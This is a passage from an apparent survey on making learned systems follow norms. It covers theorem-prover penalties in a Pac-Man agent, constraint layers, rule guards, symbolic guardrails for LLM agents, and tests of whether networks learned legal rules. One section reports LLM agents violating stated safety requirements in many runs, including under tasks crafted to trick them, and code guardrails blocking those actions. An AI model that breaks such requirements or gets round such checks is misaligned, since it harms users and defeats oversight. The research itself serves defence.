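Real norms have definitions, exceptions and priorities, so it may not be obvious whether an action breaks them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated premises, to decide when to penalise a learning agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time.

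The agent played a small version of Pac-Man. It earned 500 points for eating all the food and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. After eating a special pellet, it could also eat the ghost for 200 points. Neufeld gave the agent a duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not benevolent, and eating the ghost counted as eating a person. At each move, the prover combined these norms with the state of the game. If it could prove that the move was forbidden, the agent received a penalty.

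The agent learned separate estimates of future points and future penalties. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies commit the fewest violations, since doubling every penalty leaves the order of the strategies unchanged. The developer still has to combine the two estimates. One version added them with a weight, which has to be large enough. The other considered only the moves with the lowest expected penalties and picked the one with the most expected points.

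Both versions learned the same strategy. Neufeld also tested a *supervisor*, which uses the prover during play to remove forbidden moves before the agent chooses. These are the results over 1,000 games:

| Penalties during training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
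| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone prevented five sixths of the violations. The supervisor alone prevented all of them but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on moves it could no longer make. An agent that trained with penalties and played under supervision did best. It committed only one violation in the 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost just as it ate the pellet.

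In a larger maze with two ghosts, the supervised agent that had trained without penalties still ate 0.043 ghosts per game, presumably because the ghosts sometimes trapped it and left no permitted move. The agent that trained with penalties and played unsupervised ate 0.034, since it had learned to avoid some of these traps. Combining penalties and supervision reduced the figure to 0.021. The version that put penalties strictly first stayed where it was, so it complied fully but did nothing useful, like the program that grants every loan.

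In the larger maze, the agent's inputs also limited what it could learn. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, the unsupervised agent kept avoiding both. Its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn the exception. When Neufeld gave it a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. The prover applied the norm correctly with both sets of inputs.

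Some norms do not fit this scheme. A lender might have a duty to refuse loans above the 40 percent line, and a second duty to provide debt counselling if it grants such a loan anyway. Granting the loan with counselling is better than granting it without, but Neufeld's method gives both the same penalty because both break the first duty. Neufeld suggested penalties that grow with the seriousness of the violation, and left open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without the supervisor.

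It is also hard to tell whether training with a prover works better than simpler methods. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed research published before January 2024 and found that most of it changed the reward or the agent's strategy. Few teams used the same tests, and teams generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component, not with other teams' agents.

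### Layers that correct the output

A developer can guarantee that a network's outputs follow a rule by adding a final layer that changes any outputs that break it. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that builds such layers from a file of rules. The rules may be logical statements, such as "a traffic light is never both red and green", or linear inequalities, such as "the highest recorded temperature is at least as high as the lowest".

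For the review rule, a layer can keep the probability of review at or above 1 minus the probability of approval. It leaves this applicant's approval probability at 0.3 and raises the review probability from 0.6 to 0.7. If the lender takes each action when its probability is at least 0.5, every applicant it refuses has a review probability above 0.5 and therefore gets a review. This guarantee depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8 for both actions, the lender would refuse this applicant without a review.

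A developer can attach the layer to a finished network or include it during training, so that the network learns with the corrections in place. In three applications, Stoian and colleagues report better performance when they included it during training:

| Application | Measure, from 0 to 1 | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the functions of genes | Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.225 | 0.241 |
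| Detecting road events, with 243 rules | Mean average precision | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Generating artificial data tables | F1 of models that use the data | 0.430 | 0.458 |

These improvements may not carry over to ethical norms. The rules in the table, like the earlier rule that an image shows exactly one digit, state facts. For example, a pedestrian cannot be on the left and right pavements at once. Correct labels never break such rules, so any prediction that does must contain a mistake. But an ethical norm can forbid what the task label supports, as the 40 percent rule does for the warehouse worker. Enforcing such a norm will lower the network's agreement with the task labels, however well the layer works.

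The guarantee covers only the relation between the outputs. If a road-event network fails to detect a traffic light, it can output "no traffic light" and "no colour", which satisfies every rule but is still wrong. If a norm depends on the loan file, the developer would also have to pass the share of income to the layer along with the outputs, and ensure that the layer corrects the decision without changing the share.

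Other layers enforce fairness. The one in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) changes the network's scores as little as possible while making the group averages nearly equal. It corrects a whole batch of people at once, so one person's corrected score may depend on who else is in the batch. In tests that predicted smiles and ages from photos of faces, networks with this layer met the fairness limits, but so did networks trained with penalties. The guarantee is still useful for data that differ from the test data.

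*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) guarantees that two people who differ only in protected characteristics receive the same decision. Its program varies the sex, race or age in an applicant's file in every possible way and returns the decision that the network gives to most of the versions. The guarantee covers every possible applicant and requires no retraining, which would help a company that bought its network from someone else. Checking the versions one by one is slow when there are many characteristics, so the program uses a mathematical solver to search for files that would receive a different decision.

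A lender that trains its own network could get the same guarantee by leaving the protected characteristics out of the input. Neither method deals with proxies, such as living in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a program that gives everyone the same answer satisfies their definition perfectly, although it predicts poorly.

### Rules outside the network

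A rule can also stay outside the network, where people can read and change it without retraining. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-part architecture for AI agents. A *moral module* uses explicit reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A *decision-making module*, which may be a neural network, chooses an action of a permitted kind. A *guard* then checks the chosen action and blocks it if it isn't of a permitted kind.

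Their example is a chatbot that provides therapy. At first, the moral module has one rule for protecting private information and another, with higher priority, for respecting a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. The privacy rule covers the patient's location, so the chatbot does nothing. A human adviser reviews the case and says the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a new rule that takes priority over privacy. The guard can later check that the number the chatbot wants to call belongs to an emergency service.

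The adviser gives a reason along with the verdict, which makes the correction easy to inspect. The labels used to train Guarini's network gave no reasons. But in a harder case from the same example, the patient asks the chatbot not to intervene. The rules about wishes and harm now conflict, and neither has priority. The moral module therefore permits both actions and leaves the most serious decision in the example to the decision-making module, which is the hardest part to inspect. Goodall's crash rules similarly left unresolved cases to a neural network.

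How much the guard can guarantee depends on the action. Looking up a phone number is easy to check, but Jahn and colleagues accept that the check may be only probabilistic when an action's consequences are uncertain. They mention two small implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and plan to measure how much performance the agent loses and how reliably it complies.

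*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured both for *symbolic guardrails*, which are simpler checks that use ordinary program code to inspect what an agent is about to do. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

Many safety tests for agents contain no rule precise enough for such code to enforce. Of the 80 tests the researchers reviewed, 61 percent gave the agent no safety requirements and another 24 percent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The researchers also examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. A language model wrote the medical requirements because the original test had none. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent, and all but five of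 those 93 needed only simple checks.

They then ran agents with and without the guardrails. In both conditions, the agent's instructions included all the requirements:

| Agent | Model | Runs with a violation, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
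| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Guardrails reduced violations of these requirements to zero because the code rejected every forbidden action. The agents did not complete fewer tasks. The gains for the in-car and medical agents were statistically significant, while those for the airline agents could be due to chance. The medical agent completed slightly more tasks (64 percent) in its original form, which had more general tools, but it broke a requirement in 39 percent of runs.

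Hong and colleagues think the gains came from the error messages. When the code blocks an action, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else. If a loan agent proposed instalments of 900 euros to the warehouse worker, the message could state that they exceeded 40 percent of her income, and the agent could then offer 700 euros over a longer period. A classifier that can only grant or refuse a loan can't adjust the terms, so a block may hurt its performance more.

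GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, and newer ones may break fewer rules on their own. The violation rate fell from 52 percent with GPT-4o to 20 percent with GPT-5. But a lower rate still leaves some violations, and users can raise it by trying to cause them. When the researchers wrote tasks meant to trick the medical agent, it broke a requirement in 62 percent of runs.

The researchers had to change 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools to give the guardrail code the facts it needed. They also left out ten medical requirements that only an expert could have turned into code, such as the right units for each drug.

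The other 26 percent of requirements were hard to express in code for a different reason. They concerned matters such as tone, invented information, or whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. A developer can replace the compensation requirement with a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but it will turn away a customer who asks for "some money back". The lender does something similar when it replaces "do not exploit people in difficulty" with the 40 percent rule.

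### When is a rule worth learning?

A network usually doesn't need to learn a rule that a program can check at decision time, such as the 40 percent rule, because the network could at best match the program. Checking the rule separately also leaves the repayment forecast unchanged.

The Pac-Man results suggest an exception when early actions affect which options remain later. An agent that learned the rule during training can then plan around it, while an agent that only has its forbidden moves blocked may get stuck. Both agents still benefit from the check. Granting or refusing a loan is a single decision that involves little planning, so this is a weak reason to learn the rule in the lending example.

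Training a network to follow a rule makes more sense when the lender has the relevant facts only for old cases. For instance, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's fairness rules use sex or race during training, but the lender doesn't need to ask new applicants for either. Without those facts, the lender can't check the rule for each person, so it gives up the guarantee that the rule is followed.

Learning is also necessary when a rule's terms are vague or when someone has to perceive the relevant facts. A loan file has no column showing whether an applicant is in difficulty, but a letter to the bank might mention an eviction or a sick child. A network could learn from human labels to recognise such letters, and a program could then send every applicant the network flags to a specialist adviser.

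The program would apply its part of the rule without error, but the result would still depend on the network. If the network missed one in ten letters from people in difficulty, a tenth of those applicants would never reach the adviser. The log would contain no violations, because the program checks each decision against the network's output, not against the letter.

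## Does high accuracy show that the network learned the rule?

A network can score 99 percent on ordinary test cases while ignoring a third of the rule behind the labels. Researchers have shown this by writing a rule themselves, generating artificial cases from it and training networks on them. Because they know the rule, they can work out the right answer for any case they invent, including cases meant to expose a particular mistake. They can rarely do this with real loan files or court judgments.

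### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a network that classifies legal cases well also has an acceptable *rationale*, the rule or set of conditions that justifies a decision. He invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men
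2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years
3. be married to the patient
4. not be absent from the UK
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the spouse was an out-patient

Twelve features described these facts. Another 52 were noise, with no bearing on the outcome.

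Bench-Capon's program generated 2,400 applicants as training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, it made 200 ineligible applicants fail that condition and filled in their other features at random, so most of them failed several conditions at once. He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, which scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent on 2,000 new cases generated in the same way.

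He then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, so even a 20-year-old would have qualified for the benefit. In the network with three hidden layers, the output varied with age and sex, but it rose at far too young an age, and the gap between the thresholds for women and men was 15 years instead of five. This network came closest to the correct age condition but had the lowest accuracy. All three networks ignored the condition about distance.

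### Why four conditions are enough

The networks could afford to ignore two conditions because an applicant who failed one of them usually failed another as well. Bench-Capon assumed that a randomly generated applicant has an even chance of meeting any given condition. Suppose a program checks only k of the six. It wrongly accepts an applicant only if the generator made that person fail one of the unchecked conditions and the person happens to meet all k checked ones. Among the 1,200 ineligible applicants, the expected number of such mistakes is:

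$$1200 \times \frac{6-k}{6} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

| Conditions checked | Applicants wrongly accepted | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |

Bench-Capon put the last figure at 98.95 percent, very close to the accuracy his networks achieved. When he tested the networks on ineligible applicants who each failed only one condition, accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 percent.

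### The replication

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and set the distance at 50 miles. They ran each version 50 times on freshly generated data, and added training sets of 50,000 cases because the original networks might have been trained on too few.

They also turned Bench-Capon's age and distance plots into *dedicated test sets*, in which only one condition of a known rule can change the right answer. In the patient–distance test, for example, every applicant meets the other five conditions, and half live at the wrong distance for their spouse's type of care. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for networks with one hidden layer:

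| Training cases | Ineligible applicants in training | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age–sex test | Patient–distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | Usually fail several conditions | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 | Fail exactly one | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 | Usually fail several conditions | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 | Fail exactly one | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

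A program that accepts everyone scores 50 percent on the patient–distance test, so the network in the top row had learned almost nothing about distance. On the age–sex test, where 57.5 percent of applicants are ineligible, the same network did worse than a program that refuses everyone.

We can estimate why from the value ranges that Steging and colleagues give for each feature. Only 19 percent of random applicants have enough contributions, and only 30 percent have little enough capital. Of the 200 applicants whom the generator makes fail the distance condition, only about one meets all the other conditions, so the whole training set of 2,400 contains roughly one case in which distance alone decides the outcome. The larger set of 50,000 contains about 20 such cases, while a set of 2,400 single-failure cases contains 200. By the same estimate, a program that ignored both age and distance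 would score 99.8 percent on the ordinary test, the same as the network trained on the larger set.

The two conditions are not too hard for networks of this size. Steging and colleagues also generated cases without noise features, from a rule with only the age and distance conditions. Networks trained on those cases scored at least 97 percent on both dedicated tests, whichever way the researchers generated the ineligible applicants.

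The table also shows that, at both sizes, training on single-failure cases gave a much better rationale but a slightly lower score on the ordinary test. A developer who picked the network with the highest ordinary accuracy would therefore have picked one with a much worse rationale.

### A real rule from Dutch law

The benefit was fictional, so Steging and colleagues also tested a rule from the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage suffered by someone else. In their version, the duty to repair requires that there is damage, that the person's act caused it, that the act was unlawful, and that it is *imputable* to the person through fault, by law or by common opinion. If the act broke a statutory duty, that duty must also have been intended to prevent such damage. Ten yes-or-no facts determine the outcome, giving 1,024 possible cases. There is a duty to repair in 112 of them.

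With 5,000 training cases, the networks scored at or near 100 percent on every test. This is weak evidence that they learned the rule, because 5,000 random draws include almost every possible case, and a lookup table would score about as well. When the researchers trained them on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, they still scored 98 to 99 percent on the ordinary test.

On the dedicated test for imputability, the networks trained on 500 cases scored 91 to 94 percent. But a program that always answers "yes" would score 87.5 percent, because 112 of the 128 test cases have a duty to repair. Only the other 16 cases show whether a network takes imputability into account. The correct output for these was 0, but the network with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875. Steging and colleagues concluded that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

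The network may have failed somewhat less often than the paper reports. The paper takes the average output of 0.875 to mean that the network got 87.5 percent of these cases wrong, or 14 out of 16. But the same network's accuracy of 91.45 percent means it made only about 11 mistakes on the whole test, so it must have got at least about five of the 16 right. The network with two hidden layers made about seven mistakes, so it got at least half of them right. The average output and the accuracies may come from different runs, but both indicate that the network often labels people liable for acts that are not imputable to them.

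The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this. Half of its cases come from the 912 in which there is no duty to repair, and only 16 of those 912 fail only the imputability condition. A network that ignored imputability but applied the rest of the rule perfectly would therefore score 99.1 percent, higher than any of the networks trained on 500 cases. Their training sets also included only about four cases that failed on imputability alone.

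### Testing the 40 percent rule

From these experiments, Steging and colleagues derived a three-step method. The tester first measures ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough. The tester then uses knowledge of the rule to build a dedicated test set for each condition of interest, and finally compares the network's outputs on those sets with the right answers. The researchers liken this to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one component at a time against known results.

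Suppose a lender trains a network on past decisions that followed three requirements: at least two years in the current job, no unpaid debts, and instalments of no more than 40 percent of take-home income. The network agrees with 99 percent of the decisions that the lender held back for testing. To test the 40 percent rule, the lender writes new files for applicants who easily meet the other two requirements, and changes only their income and instalments:

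| Monthly income | Instalments | Share of income | Right answer | Answer if the network refuses instalments above 800 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 700 euros | 35% | Grant | Grant |
| 2,000 euros | 900 euros | 45% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3,000 euros | 900 euros | 30% | Grant | Refuse |
| 1,500 euros | 700 euros | 47% | Refuse | Grant |

The warehouse worker's loan is in the second row. A network that learned a cutoff of 800 euros instead of a share of income would classify her loan correctly and still fail half of this test. In the lender's old files, where most borrowers earn about 2,000 euros, the two rules might almost always give the same result.

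The test set should contain about as many refusals as approvals, so that a network can't score well by always giving the same answer. It should also include shares just below and just above 40 percent. Bench-Capon's retrained networks, for instance, had the five-year difference between men and women right but accepted both sexes 15 years too early, a kind of mistake that a single accuracy figure would not have identified.

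The same method would have been useful for the 2020 lending network, whose best-scoring version probably granted every loan. A dedicated test for its "motherhood fostering" rule could use high-risk applicants who are not foreign workers, half of them mothers and half of them men without dependants. The rule favours lending to the mothers and does not cover the men, whom the bank would refuse because of their risk. A program that grants every loan would score 50 percent on this test. The tester would have to write the applicants' files by hand, because the German Credit data do not reliably record sex.

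### What a dedicated test leaves open

The tester must already know the rule, or at least the condition being tested. Bench-Capon noted that he could tell his networks had missed two conditions only because he knew there were six. Dedicated tests are therefore most useful when a lender knows the rule but can't run it as a program on each new case.

A dedicated test also cannot reveal mistakes about conditions it does not cover. Steging and colleagues built such tests for two of the six benefit conditions, age and distance. A program that ignored only those two would wrongly accept a third of the ineligible applicants in the single-failure test and score 83 percent. The network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored 72 percent, so it must also have made many mistakes about contributions, marriage, absence or capital, but no dedicated test shows which of these it got wrong.

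Finally, the tests measure only a network's behavior, so a network could pass them all using internal concepts that differ from those in the rule, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. If a language model reads the rule along with the case, testers can also remove the rule and see whether the answers change, but a trained classifier has no separate rule text to remove.

Tools that explain a network's decisions do not settle whether it learned the rule. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied two of them to the benefit networks: SHAP, which scores each feature's influence, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers around one case. SHAP did reveal the problem in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, showing that sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential features and that distance had no more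 influence than the noise.

For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP rated both distance and patient type as important, which gave no sign of a problem. Yet this network scored only 64 percent on the patient–distance test, because it combined the two features incorrectly. A list of influential features cannot show whether a network favours short distances for in-patients and long ones for out-patients, as the rule requires.

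### Did better training data solve the problem?

One could reply that the fault lies in the training data and not in neural networks, because the networks did well once the data contained enough cases in which each condition mattered. With 50,000 single-failure cases, they scored 97 to 99 percent on the two dedicated tests, and the age cutoffs appeared at the correct values, 60 and 65.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) made this repair the fourth step of their method in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*. If a network fails a dedicated test, the developer retrains it on data designed to correct the failure. They tried this on artificial cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had helped build a model of this area of law, in which 32 yes-or-no facts determine five issues. A case counts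 as a violation only if all five issues are true.

The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After training on 5,000 ordinary cases, the networks scored 99.5 on the ordinary test but only 93.1 and 94.9 on the dedicated tests for the two most complicated issues. The researchers then trained new networks on cases in which every non-violation failed on a single issue. Scores on those two tests rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the ordinary score rose to 99.9, so in this experiment the networks learned a better rationale without losing accuracy.

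Court records are smaller and messier than this, so Steging and colleagues also trained networks on fewer cases, on cases with missing facts, and on cases in which they had randomly reversed some of the facts. The tailored data helped most when there were few training cases. It also gave better results than ordinary data at every rate of missing facts below 100 percent, and when fewer than about 30 percent of the facts were reversed. Errors in real records are less random, for example when older judgments all follow an interpretation that courts have since abandoned. The researchers suggest reversing groups of related facts as a more realistic test, but did not try it.

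The repair works well, but like the test, it requires someone to know the conditions in order to produce cases that fail exactly one of them. Steging and colleagues concede that when the rule is fully known, as in their experiments, a structured model of it would be more accurate than their networks and easier to explain.

Real data might contain enough single-failure cases without any such effort. Bench-Capon considered this possibility for the benefit he studied. People tend to apply only if they have some chance of qualifying, so rejected applicants might narrowly fail one or two conditions. But this assumes that applicants understand the conditions, and he warned against relying on it where nobody knows the rule in advance. A lender's files could be even less suitable than his ordinary cases if, like the German Credit dataset, they include no refused applicants.

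### Learning the facts and programming the rule

Several teams in AI and law avoid the problem by using a network only to identify which legally relevant facts are present in a case. A program then applies the rule to those facts.

These systems often describe cases in terms of *factors*, typical patterns of facts that favour one side. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests how language models reason about precedents, represents a case as a pair (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winning side.

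Rule-based models of this kind can be accurate when their inputs are right. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2020) compared one with earlier machine learning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The rule-based model reproduced the court's decisions more accurately and could identify the issue that decided each case. The comparison favours the rule-based model, though, because a person who has read the case normally decides which basic factors are present, while the machine-learning systems had to start from the text.

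Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, used a network to find the factors. To label the training data, 27 final-year law students read the court's reasoning in 695 cases about the right to a fair trial over one week and marked which of 5 issues and 18 intermediate factors applied. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.55 to 0.57. A language model then learned to predict these labels from the court's description of the facts, and the rule-based model could use those predictions to justify an outcome. The network did best on common issues and factors, so it could still miss a rare factor in a case that depends on it.

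The description of the facts may also leave out something the court relied on. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), people who read only the facts of a case could not classify the verdict accurately, whether or not they had a legal background. A network may therefore misclassify some verdicts even if it has learned everything it could from the text.

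*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a more recent hybrid, built for Dutch insolvency law, in which language models supply the inputs. The relevant rule lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors. For example, a director might take over the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and deduct its price from a loan he says he made to the company. A hand-written program applies the statute, including details such as what counts as one year before 29 February. Language models extract the dates and other plain facts. They also search 846 past judgments for help with three vaguer questions: whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether the people involved knew or should have known that it would.

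On ten test cases, the system handled most criteria reasonably well but did poorly on the question of knowledge. People also find this the hardest question to settle from documents, because it depends on whether the bankruptcy was reasonably foreseeable at the time. Ten cases, all labelled by one of the researchers, are too few for a reliable error rate. But they illustrate how the program in a hybrid cannot leave out a condition as the benefit networks did. The remaining errors are in the inputs, and a lawyer can see which input was wrong.

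Each input then needs its own test, because a network may predict a factor from a surface pattern, such as a familiar phrase. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for 26 trade-secret factors in the internal values of three small language models. A simple classifier identified every factor from those values almost perfectly. But another classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words did nearly as well, so the experiment could not distinguish the factors from the wording that usually expresses them. One factor is that a competitor could learn the secret by taking the product apart. A test for it would need passages with the same vocabulary but a different answer, such as one in which a rival's engineers take the product apart but cannot recover the formula that way.

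## Do the network's internal concepts match those in the rule?

Suppose a lender flags an application for human review if the applicant is in financial hardship or has dependants. A network might flag exactly the right applications while wrongly recording everyone with dependants as in hardship. Tests of the flags would not reveal this error. The lender would discover it only when using the hardship records for something else, such as deciding who should receive debt advice.

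### Where a network keeps its concepts

The simplest design, used in the 2020 lending network, has one set of internal values for all purposes, and nothing separates functional conditions from normative ones. Separate output heads don't separate them either, because every head takes the same internal values as input.

In a *concept bottleneck*, the first part of the network outputs a short list of named concepts, such as "hardship" and "dependants", with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each. The second part computes the decision from this list alone. A loan officer can read the list, correct a value and see whether the decision changes. In the standard version, the second part is a simple layer that learns a weight for each concept. A *neuro-symbolic predictor* uses a fixed rule instead, so the network only has to learn to recognise the concepts.

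However, the developer chooses the names. Unless the training data include labels for hardship itself, the network learns what to count as "hardship" only from the final flags. Developers often leave out such concept labels because they are expensive to collect.

Another design processes different kinds of information in parallel streams and joins them before the final answer. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a two-stream model that predicts which ethical theory best fits a moral dilemma. They collected 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 theories, mostly from personal stories on online forums. When they could not find enough cases for a theory, they used the language model DeepSeek to generate more.

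The normative stream starts with three scores from DeepSeek, which show how closely a case fits consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology (the ethics of duties and rights). The scores add up to 1, so a case can belong partly to all three. The other stream contains 1,920 numbers that represent the text, along with categories such as the severity of the consequences and the principles that the action upheld or violated. A set of standard classifiers then uses both streams to choose one of the 15 theories:

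| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both streams | 88.9% |
| Text and context, without the theory scores | 85.6% |
| Text and theory scores, without the context | 81.1% |
| Text alone | 77.8% |

Random guessing would score 6.7 percent. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the theory scores and context add useful structure to the wording of the cases. The paper does not give the number of test cases, but every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests there were 90. If so, removing the theory scores led to three fewer correct answers, and removing the context led to seven fewer.

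The theory scores also nearly reveal the answer. Each of the three broad schools contains five of the 15 theories, so a high score for deontology nearly rules out the ten theories in the other two schools. The wording of the cases may help in a similar way. For example, the model never confused divine command theory with another theory, perhaps because those cases mention God.

Aijaz and colleagues also wanted to use the model's probabilities to measure how much the theories disagree about a case. They used entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. A standard rescaling reduced the average entropy from 1.66 to 0.61 without adding any information about the cases, so the measured disagreement depends partly on a setting the developer chose.

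The streams stay separate only until the classifiers receive all the features together. The model also makes no practical decision, such as granting a loan, so it cannot show whether a network keeps the task and the norm separate.

### Twenty-seven ways to get every flag right

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews how reasoning shortcuts arise when a network learns named concepts only from the final answers. With such a shortcut, the network's answers are accurate and comply with the rule, but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

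The lender's rule, "flag if hardship or dependants", is simple enough to count the possibilities. Each applicant is in one of four situations, and the network must assign values for both concepts to each situation:

| True situation | Correct flag | Concept values that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Neither |
| Hardship only | Yes | Hardship only, dependants only, or both |
| Dependants only | Yes | Hardship only, dependants only, or both |
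| Both | Yes | Hardship only, dependants only, or both |

The first situation allows one choice and each of the others allows three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments produce every flag correctly. Only one of them also gets both concepts right in every situation. Among the other 26, one swaps hardship and dependants, and another records hardship alone for everybody it flags. A test that checks only the flags cannot distinguish between networks that use these 27 assignments.

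The general formula for the number of shortcuts is:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g\big\} - 1$$

Here g is a true situation that occurs in the training data, α is one complete assignment of concept values to situations, and β is the rule that turns concept values into a flag. The term in braces is 1 if the assignment gets every flag right and 0 otherwise. In the example, 27 of the 256 possible assignments get every flag right. One is the correct assignment, and the other 26 are shortcuts. If no applicant in the training data had both hardship and dependants, the network could assign that situation any of the four values, and 36 assignments would get every flag right.

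Once all four situations appear in the data, adding more applicants with the same kind of label doesn't reduce the number of assignments that fit. More detailed labels would reduce it. For example, if reviewers recorded a different code for each situation, only the correct assignment would fit. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The lender's rule is symmetric because swapping hardship and dependants doesn't change it.

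The formula counts possible shortcuts, but a network might still happen to learn the right concepts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens when networks learn to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every pair of digits but gave only the sums. For each of three training methods, they collected 30 networks that fitted the data almost perfectly. Depending on the method, 83 to 100 percent of them had learned a shortcut.

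In their review, Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm if a user wants only accurate answers that comply with the rule. A lender that uses only the flags could therefore ignore shortcuts. But they cause problems if the lender tells a well-off mother that it flagged her for financial hardship, or changes the rule so that hardship and dependants lead to different decisions.

### When pedestrians count as red lights

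A self-driving car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians has the same problem. Its network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop for both. Suppose an engineer installs the network in an ambulance and adds a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then fail to stop for a pedestrian, even though it applied its rules correctly to the concepts it had.

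Marconato and colleagues measured how well networks learn such concepts from real dashboard-camera images. The dataset, BDD-OIA, has labels for four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and for 21 concepts. The researchers used DeepProbLog, a system that calculates the probability of each action from the traffic rules and the network's concept probabilities. These are the average F1 scores out of 100:

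| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and a penalty for using too few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The network with the best concepts was the worst of the three at choosing actions, so a developer who compared only the action scores would have rejected it. Shortcuts only partly explain the low concept scores. Even a network that learned its concepts directly from the concept labels scored 60.3, and many of those labels wrongly mark concepts needed for left turns as absent. The gap between about 39 and 60 is therefore a fairer measure of the problem than the gap between 39 and 100.

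Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, created artificial traffic scenes to test the ambulance rule. They trained several kinds of network under the ordinary rules, then measured their choice of actions under the new one. The F1 scores here run from 0 to 1:

| Network | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rule |
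|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
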